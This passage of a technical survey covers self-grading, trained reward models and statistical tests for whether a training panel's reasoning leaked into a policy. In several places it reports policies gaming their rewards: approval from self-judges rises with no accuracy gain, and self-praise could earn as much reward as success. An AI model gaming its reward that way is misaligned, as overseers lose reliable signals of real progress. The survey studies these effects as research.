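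The Gemma replication used Qwen3-4B, with reasoning switched on, as the blind solver instead of Gemma. The false-positive rate stayed at about 0.005, or one ambiguous question among roughly 200 wrong answers. That is an excellent result, but the reward now depended on another developer's model, so this was no longer strict self-grading. The leak would probably be narrow, because the reward compares only final answers. It can pass on Qwen3-4B's answers, including its mistakes, but it doesn't favour Qwen's way of reaching them. Even so, a developer who claims that no outside knowledge entered the reward couldn't use this setup. Gemma might have been a good enough solver with room to reason, but Zhou didn't test this.

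Blind solving kept the policy from gaming the reward in these runs but didn't make it better at maths. In the three Gemma seeds that used blind solving, accuracy started at 24.2% and ended at 21.1%, 25.8% and 23.1%. Blind solving also needs a final answer that code can compare, which rules out essays and most proofs.

The same idea might help if a self-judge has to read a panel's attempts. Making it commit to an answer before it sees them should reduce their influence on its verdict, though nobody seems to have tried this.

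### Self-judges that improved the policy

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, got better results from self-grading. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 maths problems whose answers a simple rule couldn't check, and withheld the correct answers from the judges. Each judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. The table shows the policy's average score on five maths competitions after training with different judges.

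| Judge | Policy's average |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the same model as the policy | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained to judge the policy's answers | 37.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge Llama-3.1-8B's answers | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge Qwen3-8B's answers | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge the policy's answers | 43.4 |

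The self-judge raised the average by 3.6 points, while the larger Llama judge raised it by only half a point. The self-judge's gain can't have come from an outside judge's knowledge. The competitions are small, so a difference of about a point means little, but 3.6 points across five of them is more convincing.

The judge's extra reasoning may explain why self-grading helped here and failed in the GSM8K experiments. Aggarwal and colleagues trained the policy with its long thinking switched off, while the judge wrote out its reasoning. Zhou's judge had at most 256 tokens, and Wang's gave a one-word verdict. A judge is more likely to find mistakes when it can put more effort into checking an answer than the policy put into writing it. The studies also used different models and problems, so this is only a likely explanation.

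Self-grading can also supplement a reward from another source. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks such as finding objects in a simulated house or shopping on a simulated website. Before each action, the policy wrote a short assessment of its progress. The code converted a positive assessment to +0.1, a neutral one to 0 and a negative one to −0.1, and added the total to the reward for completing the task. This is self-grading with current weights, because the model being trained writes every assessment.

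A policy that praised itself at ten steps in a row would earn as much reward as it would for success. The method, Self-Guide, limits this risk by varying the weight of the self-assessments in the reward. The weight was zero for the first 40 training steps, rose to its full value by step 50, stayed there until step 70 and faded towards zero by step 80.

With Qwen3-4B, success on the household tasks was 86.7% with GRPO alone, 91.4% when the policy also wrote assessments, and 96.9% when those assessments also counted toward the reward. On the shopping tasks, the figures were 71.9%, 77.3% and 78.1%. Writing the assessments produced most of the gain on the shopping tasks, so only part of Self-Guide's success supports using self-grading as a reward. The task reward also kept training tied to real success, which wouldn't be true for a policy trained only on its own approval.

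### Reward models trained for the policy

The best judge in Aggarwal and colleagues' comparison was a 32B reward model (a judge trained to supply rewards) whose training used the policy's own answers. It produced a better policy than GPT-OSS-120B did, though GPT-OSS-120B is almost four times its size and was only prompted to judge. To train the 32B judge, they took 16 answers from the policy for each question and had GPT-OSS-120B label them right or wrong. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the judge when its verdict matched the label. This training finished before the policy's began.

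Practice on other models' answers produced slightly worse policies than no practice. The judges became more accurate on the kind of answers they practised on, but not on the policy's answers.

For a developer worried about leakage, this judge is a poor substitute for a self-judge. Its weights come from a model much stronger than the policy, and it was trained to recognize right answers partly from GPT-OSS-120B's labels. The 18,774 labels carry at most one bit each, so they can't have conveyed much of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, but they can pass on its consistent mistakes. Liu and colleagues saw a related problem when judges that had learned from GPT-OSS-120B rewarded answers that GPT-OSS-120B overrated. When Aggarwal and colleagues applied the same training to the 1.7B self-judge, its accuracy hardly changed and the policy did no better. In their experiments, training the judge helped only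 when the judge was stronger than the policy.

Other methods keep training the judge while the policy learns. *EvoLM* (2026) alternates between updating the policy and updating a model that writes the scoring rubrics. The policy averaged 69.3% on the paper's benchmarks, ahead of a version that finished training the rubric writer first. The paper attributes this to rubrics needing to change with the policy to keep distinguishing its better answers from its worse ones. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses one set of Qwen3-8B weights for both the policy and the rubric writer, but a frozen Qwen3-1.7B applies the rubrics. That second model can still influence the policy through the scores it gives, though less than if it also chose the criteria.

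Even with a trained judge, a policy can get worse late in a long run. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared 4B judges with and without special training, using a 4B policy. With a trained judge that reasoned before its verdict, the policy's rating on a gold-standard measure peaked at 803 and then dropped to 501 by step 460, when the policy with an untrained judge was at 542. Comparing only the peaks would have hidden this decline. When the judges gave only a verdict, the policy with the trained judge stayed ahead throughout.

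### Learning to predict another model's scores

In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind HACPO, taught a model to grade itself using an outside judge's scores. In their method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE), the policy writes an answer and then predicts the scores from 0 to 9 that the judge, GPT-5.4, will give it for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

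Training alternates between two phases. The first uses GRPO with the reward

r = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − e/9)²

where q is GPT-5.4's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and e is the average error of the policy's five predictions. An average error of one point makes the squared term 0.79, and an error of three points makes it 0.44. The second phase replaces the policy's predictions with GPT-5.4's actual scores and fine-tunes on those, with a loss mask that leaves out the answer itself.

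The untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, given a few examples, could already predict the scores fairly well. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers to everyday requests, the squared term averaged 0.63. SEE raised it to 0.73 with 160 training questions, while reinforcement learning with the same reward but no fine-tuning phase reached 0.68 with about 5,000 questions. SEE also did better when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the scores. Each condition had only one run.

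This isn't self-grading during training, because GPT-5.4 provides the reward, most of which comes from its scores for the answer. The mask doesn't change this, because it affects only the fine-tuning phase. It also does the opposite of a mask that excludes a panel's text, since it leaves only tokens that GPT-5.4 chose in the loss.

Training would look more like self-grading if a developer used the finished model's score predictions as the reward in a later run. No outside model would be involved, but the judge would have learned to apply GPT-5.4's standards. Five ten-point scores carry up to 16.6 bits per answer, five times as much as a single score. Zhang and colleagues argue that training mostly brings out an ability the model already had, and the untrained model's performance supports them. Still, some of the improvement must come from what the model learned from GPT-5.4's scores. The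 agreement with Claude and Gemini could reflect a general sense of quality, or preferences the large models share. To establish that a model is strictly its own judge, the developer has to check where its judging ability came from as well as whose weights produce the scores.

### When self-grading is informative

A rise in the scores a policy gives itself is almost no evidence of better reasoning, since approval rose sharply in most of Zhou's runs with no gain in accuracy. Higher accuracy on new questions is much better evidence, provided the answers are marked with a key that neither the policy nor the judge has seen. If the reward came from a self-judge that never sees the panel's text, the accuracy gain can't have come from another model's verdicts, though it could still have come from panel text in the policy's prompt. If accuracy doesn't rise, the result is harder to interpret, because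 the judge may have been too weak to reward real improvement.

A developer can estimate the risk before training by having the self-judge mark a few hundred answers to questions with known solutions. Zhou's risk score multiplies the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts by the share of answers that are wrong. For the 4B policy this is 0.65 × 0.79, or 0.51, so about half of its answers before training were mistakes that it accepted. A higher score means that training has more accepted mistakes to reinforce. The developer should repeat the check during training, since the judge's accuracy can fall.

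Self-grading is most likely to teach the policy something when checking an answer is easier than writing it, or when the judge can reason for longer than the policy could. Blind solving is the better choice if the question has a short final answer and the solver is usually right. Open-ended tasks have no final answer to compare and usually no answer key to show when the judge has been fooled. Critiques could help there, as they did in the debate experiment, but a developer would still need people or an independent model to check a sample of the results.

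## How can one test whether reasoning leaked?

Suppose a policy trained with a panel answers 62% of new questions correctly, and an otherwise identical policy trained without one answers 60%. The extra two points might come from the panel's reasoning, chance, longer prompts or practice at comparing answers. To tell these causes apart, a developer has to run several other versions of the training and examine how the policies reason as well as how often they are right.

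The scores should all come from plain prompts, because a policy may do better with the panel's attempts in view without reasoning any better alone. Even a gain on plain prompts could come from a skill the policy developed on its own. Another easy check is to count references to text that isn't in the prompt, though a low count rules out only the most obvious leaks. *ViCuR* (2026), which trains image-reading models by distillation, counted the word "Hint" in students' answers and used a run without hints as the baseline.

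### Which runs to compare

| Comparison | Result that suggests leakage | Another explanation for that result |
|---|---|---|
| The same training without a panel | The panel run scores higher | The policy had more practice at comparing attempts |
| Panel text shuffled between questions | The gain disappears | Mismatched text gives no practice at checking answers to the question |
| A panel of frozen copies of the starting policy | The gain shrinks | The copies make the policy's own mistakes, so it learns less from the contrast |
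| Weaker, equal and stronger panels | The gain grows with the panel's strength | Stronger panels supply more correct answers to compare |
| Questions that only the panel could solve beforehand | The gain is concentrated there | Those questions are easier than the ones that no model solved |

The run without a panel should use the same questions, checker, number of answers and number of updates as the run with one. Two studies of self-distillation show how much such a control run can change the conclusion. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems while a frozen copy of the model scored its answers. When the copy could reason at length and was given the correct solution, the trained model's average on four maths tests rose from 35.6% to 59.4%. When the copy was given no solution, the average rose to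 60.3%. Without that second run, a developer could easily have credited the solutions with the whole gain. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) also found that copies given only the problem often did as well as or better than copies given the solution.

Shrestha and Tessier also tried shuffling the solutions, using a copy that didn't reason at length. The policy reached 59.5% when the copy saw the right solution and 67.6% when it saw the solution to a different problem. The size of the gap is uncertain because they trained each version only once, but mismatched solutions also did better on all three competition tests with 4B and 1.7B models. Mismatched solutions gave no such advantage on science questions. At least in the maths runs, the gain can't have depended on the content of the matching solutions.

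That doesn't rule out every kind of leakage, because shuffled text keeps its author's style, layout and habits. Shuffling may also work differently when the policy reads the text. In ZPPO, a policy trained with candidates for a different question did slightly worse on plain prompts than one trained with no candidates.

A random shuffle might put a geometry proof under an algebra question, and the policy could quickly learn to ignore the proof. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) adds a stricter control to a random shuffle of a teacher's choices. The stricter control reuses exactly the same words, keeps the same mix of difficulty, and agrees with the teacher on only half the prompts. A developer with a panel could similarly swap attempts between questions of the same topic, length and difficulty.

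### Separating strength from size

Panels of different strengths usually differ in size too, and larger models may write differently as well as solve more. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem in a study of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's current guess. Models had to discover a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing triples and learning whether each one fitted. The study measured bias by dividing the number of tests that contradicted the model's current guess by the number that agreed with it, so a low ratio means strong bias.

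Prompting models to test the opposite of their guess generally raised the ratio in models that reasoned at length. Jhaveri and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tests written by different teachers, without giving it that prompt.

| Teacher | Hidden rules found by Qwen3-8B | Ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B with the "opposites" prompt | 35% | 0.31 |
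| Qwen3-32B with the ordinary prompt | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B with the "opposites" prompt | 59% | 0.38 |

The last row alone would have mixed the effect of the habit with that of a larger teacher. The teacher of the same size clearly passed on the habit, although the student's higher success rate narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The larger teacher with the ordinary prompt raised the success rate much more but did not significantly change the habit. This was supervised fine-tuning, so the numbers don't predict what a panel would do, but the same design can be used to test one. The strictest version uses a panel of frozen copies of the starting policy, because they have no outside reasoning to pass on.

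A policy can lose accuracy by imitating a weaker model, as R1-Distill-7B did. In *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), JustRL-1.5B also lost accuracy when it learned from R1-Distill-1.5B, a model of the same size. A developer who sees no gain from a weak panel therefore can't conclude that the policy absorbed nothing.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

If the two policies in the opening example each answered a separate set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is

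√(0.60 × 0.40/1,000 + 0.62 × 0.38/1,000) = 0.022

or 2.2 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.3 to +6.3 points, so the two-point gap proves nothing. It would take about 4,600 questions per policy for a gap of that size to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

Giving both policies the same questions helps, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. Let b be the number that only the panel-trained policy gets right and c the number that only the other policy gets right. With n questions, the standard error is

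√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

| Design | b and c | Standard error, in points | Two-point gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of 1,000 questions | – | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Same 1,000 questions, 200 disagreements | 110 and 90 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Same 1,000 questions, 80 disagreements | 50 and 30 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

McNemar's test applies this idea to right-or-wrong answers. Jhaveri and colleagues used it to compare two versions of Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with up to five retries. The original model eventually solved 10 problems, and the one that had learned to test opposites solved 18. Their p-value of 0.039 corresponds to 10 problems that only the trained model solved and 2 that only the original solved.

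Pairing doesn't account for differences between training runs. The same procedure with a different random seed produces a different policy, and adding test questions can't show how different. Suppose that scores on the 1,000 questions vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, which is about what five repeated HACPO runs on MATH-500 suggest. With one run per version, this variation gives the gap between versions a standard error of √2 × 1, or 1.4 points. With five runs per version, the standard error is √(2/5) × 1, or 0.63 points. A two-point gap between the averages is then 3.2 standard errors, and the 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 3.5 points. That is good evidence of a difference on those questions, though other questions might give a different result.

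*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) shows how a second control run can help. It reports training an 8B model on physics problems, with and without hints about how to set them up. The model trained with hints scored 0.9 points above one control run and 1.9 above another. Both differences were too small for the experiment to detect reliably, but a developer with only the lower-scoring control run might have reported a gain of nearly two points.

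More comparisons also mean more false alarms. Running four tests on each of five versions of the training gives 20 results, and at the 5% threshold one of them should look significant by chance. The developer should therefore choose the main comparison before training starts.

### Questions that only the panel could solve

If the policy absorbs the panel's knowledge, its gains should be largest on questions that a panel member could solve before training and the policy couldn't. To test this, the developer samples many answers from each model before training, identifies those questions and excludes them from the training data. Suppose there are 200 such questions, and the policy trained with the panel solves 45% of them, while the policy trained without it solves 30%. The 15-point gap is about three standard errors, even if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples instead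 of being compared question by question.

Such questions can be scarce. If they make up 3.5% to 8% of all questions, as in the earlier calculation of complementary errors, collecting 200 of them requires a pool of 2,500 to 5,700.

Comparing the policy before and after training would be misleading, because it may learn to solve these questions without help. *What Outcome RL Buys* tracked 160 training problems that its control run had failed throughout the first 30 steps. Given eight attempts at each problem, the model solved 5.6% of them at least once before training and 34.4% after training without hints.

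Choosing questions that the policy failed also guarantees some apparent progress. If a policy solves a question 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts, and then a 34% chance of solving the question at least once in the next eight. The developer should therefore test the untrained policy again on the chosen questions, and compare the trained policies with each other, not with the scores used to select the questions.

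A real gain on these questions may not involve new ideas. The control run in *What Outcome RL Buys* improved from 16% to 26% on other problems. The share of answers it finished within the token limit rose from 39% to 69%, while accuracy on finished answers stayed at 38%. A panel that taught a policy only to be brief could produce the same pattern, so the developer should report finishing rates separately.

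### A likelihood test

Accuracy can't show whether a policy has started to reason like the panel, but probabilities can give some indication. The developer collects panel members' solutions, or traces, to questions that no run used for training. Each policy gets the plain prompt, and the code calculates the average log-probability that it gives to the tokens of a trace z:

ℓ(θ) = (1/|z|) Σₜ log π(zₜ | x, z before t; θ)

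Write θ₀ for the starting policy's weights, θₚ for the weights after training with the panel and θ_c for the weights after training without it. The test statistic is

Λ = [ℓ(θₚ) − ℓ(θ₀)] − [ℓ(θ_c) − ℓ(θ₀)]

averaged over traces and training runs. Suppose ℓ is −0.60 at the start, −0.50 after training with the panel and −0.57 after training without it. The changes are +0.10 and +0.03, so Λ is 0.07, which makes each panel token about 7% more probable than it would have been without the panel.

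The subtraction matters because training changes these probabilities even without leakage. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a policy's probability on the answers it already gives most often, so Λ could be positive even if both changes are negative. The developer should also repeat the calculation with traces from models outside the panel. If Λ is 0.06 for those traces, only 0.01 of the original Λ is specific to the panel.

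Work on detecting distillation uses similar measurements. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the raw likelihood of a teacher's outputs with a version adjusted by a comparison model. It covers 24 students, from four base models, three teachers and two sets of prompts. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) scores a student against several candidate teachers and picks the closest. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) works in the other direction. It measures how probable the student's answers are under the teacher, then does the same for answers from unrelated models. Both directions are worth testing because a policy can assign higher probability to panel traces without ever writing anything like them.

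These methods test whether a student learned directly from a teacher. Leakage from a panel whose text the policy only reads is probably fainter, so a result near zero could just mean that the test isn't sensitive enough. To check, the developer can fine-tune another policy on data that includes a small share of panel traces. If the test doesn't detect leakage in that policy, a result near zero for other policies is little evidence that they are free of it.

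The likelihood test is also better at detecting borrowed wording than borrowed ideas. A policy that has picked up phrases a panel member often uses may get a high Λ, while one that uses the panel's key substitution but words it differently may not. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) comes closer to detecting borrowed reasoning by comparing models' probabilities step by step to trace where parts of a solution came from.

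A model can also judge the similarity. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) shows a judge one trace and two anonymous solutions, and asks which solution is more like the trace in strategy, order of steps, phrasing and checking habits. The judge must ignore formulas and calculations that any solution would need. To test for leakage, one can give the judge a panel trace and one solution from each policy. If nothing leaked, it should pick the panel-trained policy's solution half the time. Over 400 questions the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so 56% would be fairly good evidence of greater similarity.

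### Style after On-Policy Reverse Distillation

Few studies measure similarity to another model after reinforcement learning. The closest example is by Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*. Their method, OPRD, uses a weaker model that has already been through reinforcement learning to speed up the training of a stronger one. Like Direct-OPD, it compares the weak model before and after that training, here by subtracting its raw token scores. The difference gives a direction d at each token, rescaled to length 1. If g is the ordinary update to the policy's raw scores from an automatic checker of final answers, the new update is

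g + λ(d · g)d

with λ = 0.5 by default. Take d = (1, 0). An update of (3, 4) becomes (4.5, 4), and an update of (−3, 4) becomes (−4.5, 4). The method therefore strengthens changes that go against the weak model as well as changes that follow it. (It phases in the former gradually.) If the checker gives no update at a token, the weak model can't create one, though it still affects which of the checker's updates count most.

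With a 4B teacher and an 8B policy from the Qwen3 family, OPRD averaged 51.9% on four maths tests over the course of training. GRPO alone averaged 39.4%, and the teacher scored 38.7%.

Park and colleagues then checked whether the policy had come to write like its teacher. They sampled 16 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and measured 101 features, such as connecting words, punctuation and sentence length. For each of five groups of features, they calculated

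s = (distance from the teacher − distance from the GRPO model) / (distance between those two)

where the GRPO model is an 8B policy trained with the checker alone. A score of −1 means the teacher's style and +1 means the GRPO model's. OPRD policies were closer to the GRPO model in all five groups throughout training. A policy trained with ordinary on-policy distillation started out closer to the GRPO model but was closer to the teacher in all five groups by the end.

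The distillation run makes this a much better test because it shows that the measure can detect a move towards the teacher. But the OPRD policy and the GRPO model started from the same 8B weights, so they would probably resemble each other even if the teacher had some influence. A second GRPO run would show how close to the teacher a policy ends up without any guidance. Park and colleagues trained each version once because of the cost, and their error bars reflect only the choice of problems and answers. The features also measure style, such as punctuation, so they could miss a method that the policy borrowed from the teacher.

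### Similar reasoning without leakage

Two models can reason alike because they learned from the same textbooks, websites and model-written solutions before the run began. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) measured whether a Qwen-based teacher and a Llama student paid most attention to the same sentences in a solution. In one comparison, their agreement was 0.70 before distillation and 0.78 after, so the 0.78 alone would greatly overstate the teacher's influence.

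Some problems have one natural solution. Almost any competent solver would add 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + … by splitting each fraction, so the policy and a panel member both doing so is not evidence of a leak. A match is informative only when it would be unlikely without the panel. If 90% of answers split the fraction in the run without a panel and 92% do in the run with one, that is little evidence of a leak, but a rise from 1% to 12% in some unusual method would be stronger evidence. The best test questions have several workable solutions, and the panel's usual one should be rare among other models.

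The most convincing design trains a deliberate difference into the other models and checks whether the student acquires it. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B to make opposite choices when a goal conflicted with human safety. Both versions then answered the same ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and fine-tuned students from other base models on those answers. In new scenarios, a Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm 58.7% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other. The two students started out identical and learned from correct answers to the same questions, so neither shared training data nor a natural solution can explain the gap.

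The gap was smaller but remained when the teachers only scored text the students had written (35.8% against 28.4%). It also varied a lot between models. With teachers built from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, one of the three students showed little difference.

Part of the signal was in the roughly 2% of tokens on which the two teachers' predictions differed. Leaving those tokens out of the loss reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points. Leaving out the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, reduced it only to 27.1, so training on fewer tokens doesn't explain the larger drop.

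Tang and Yen studied a disposition, and their student models trained directly on a teacher's text or scores. A developer could adapt the design to reasoning by using two equally accurate panels, one that prefers proof by induction and one that avoids it. Each panel would be used to train a separate policy, with the same questions and the same kind of practice. If one policy then used induction in 30% of its proofs on plain prompts and the other in 20%, and the gap persisted across several runs, the panels' habits would be the only plausible cause. This would show that a habit can pass from panel to policy under that training procedure, but subtler parts of the panel's reasoning might pass more or less easily.
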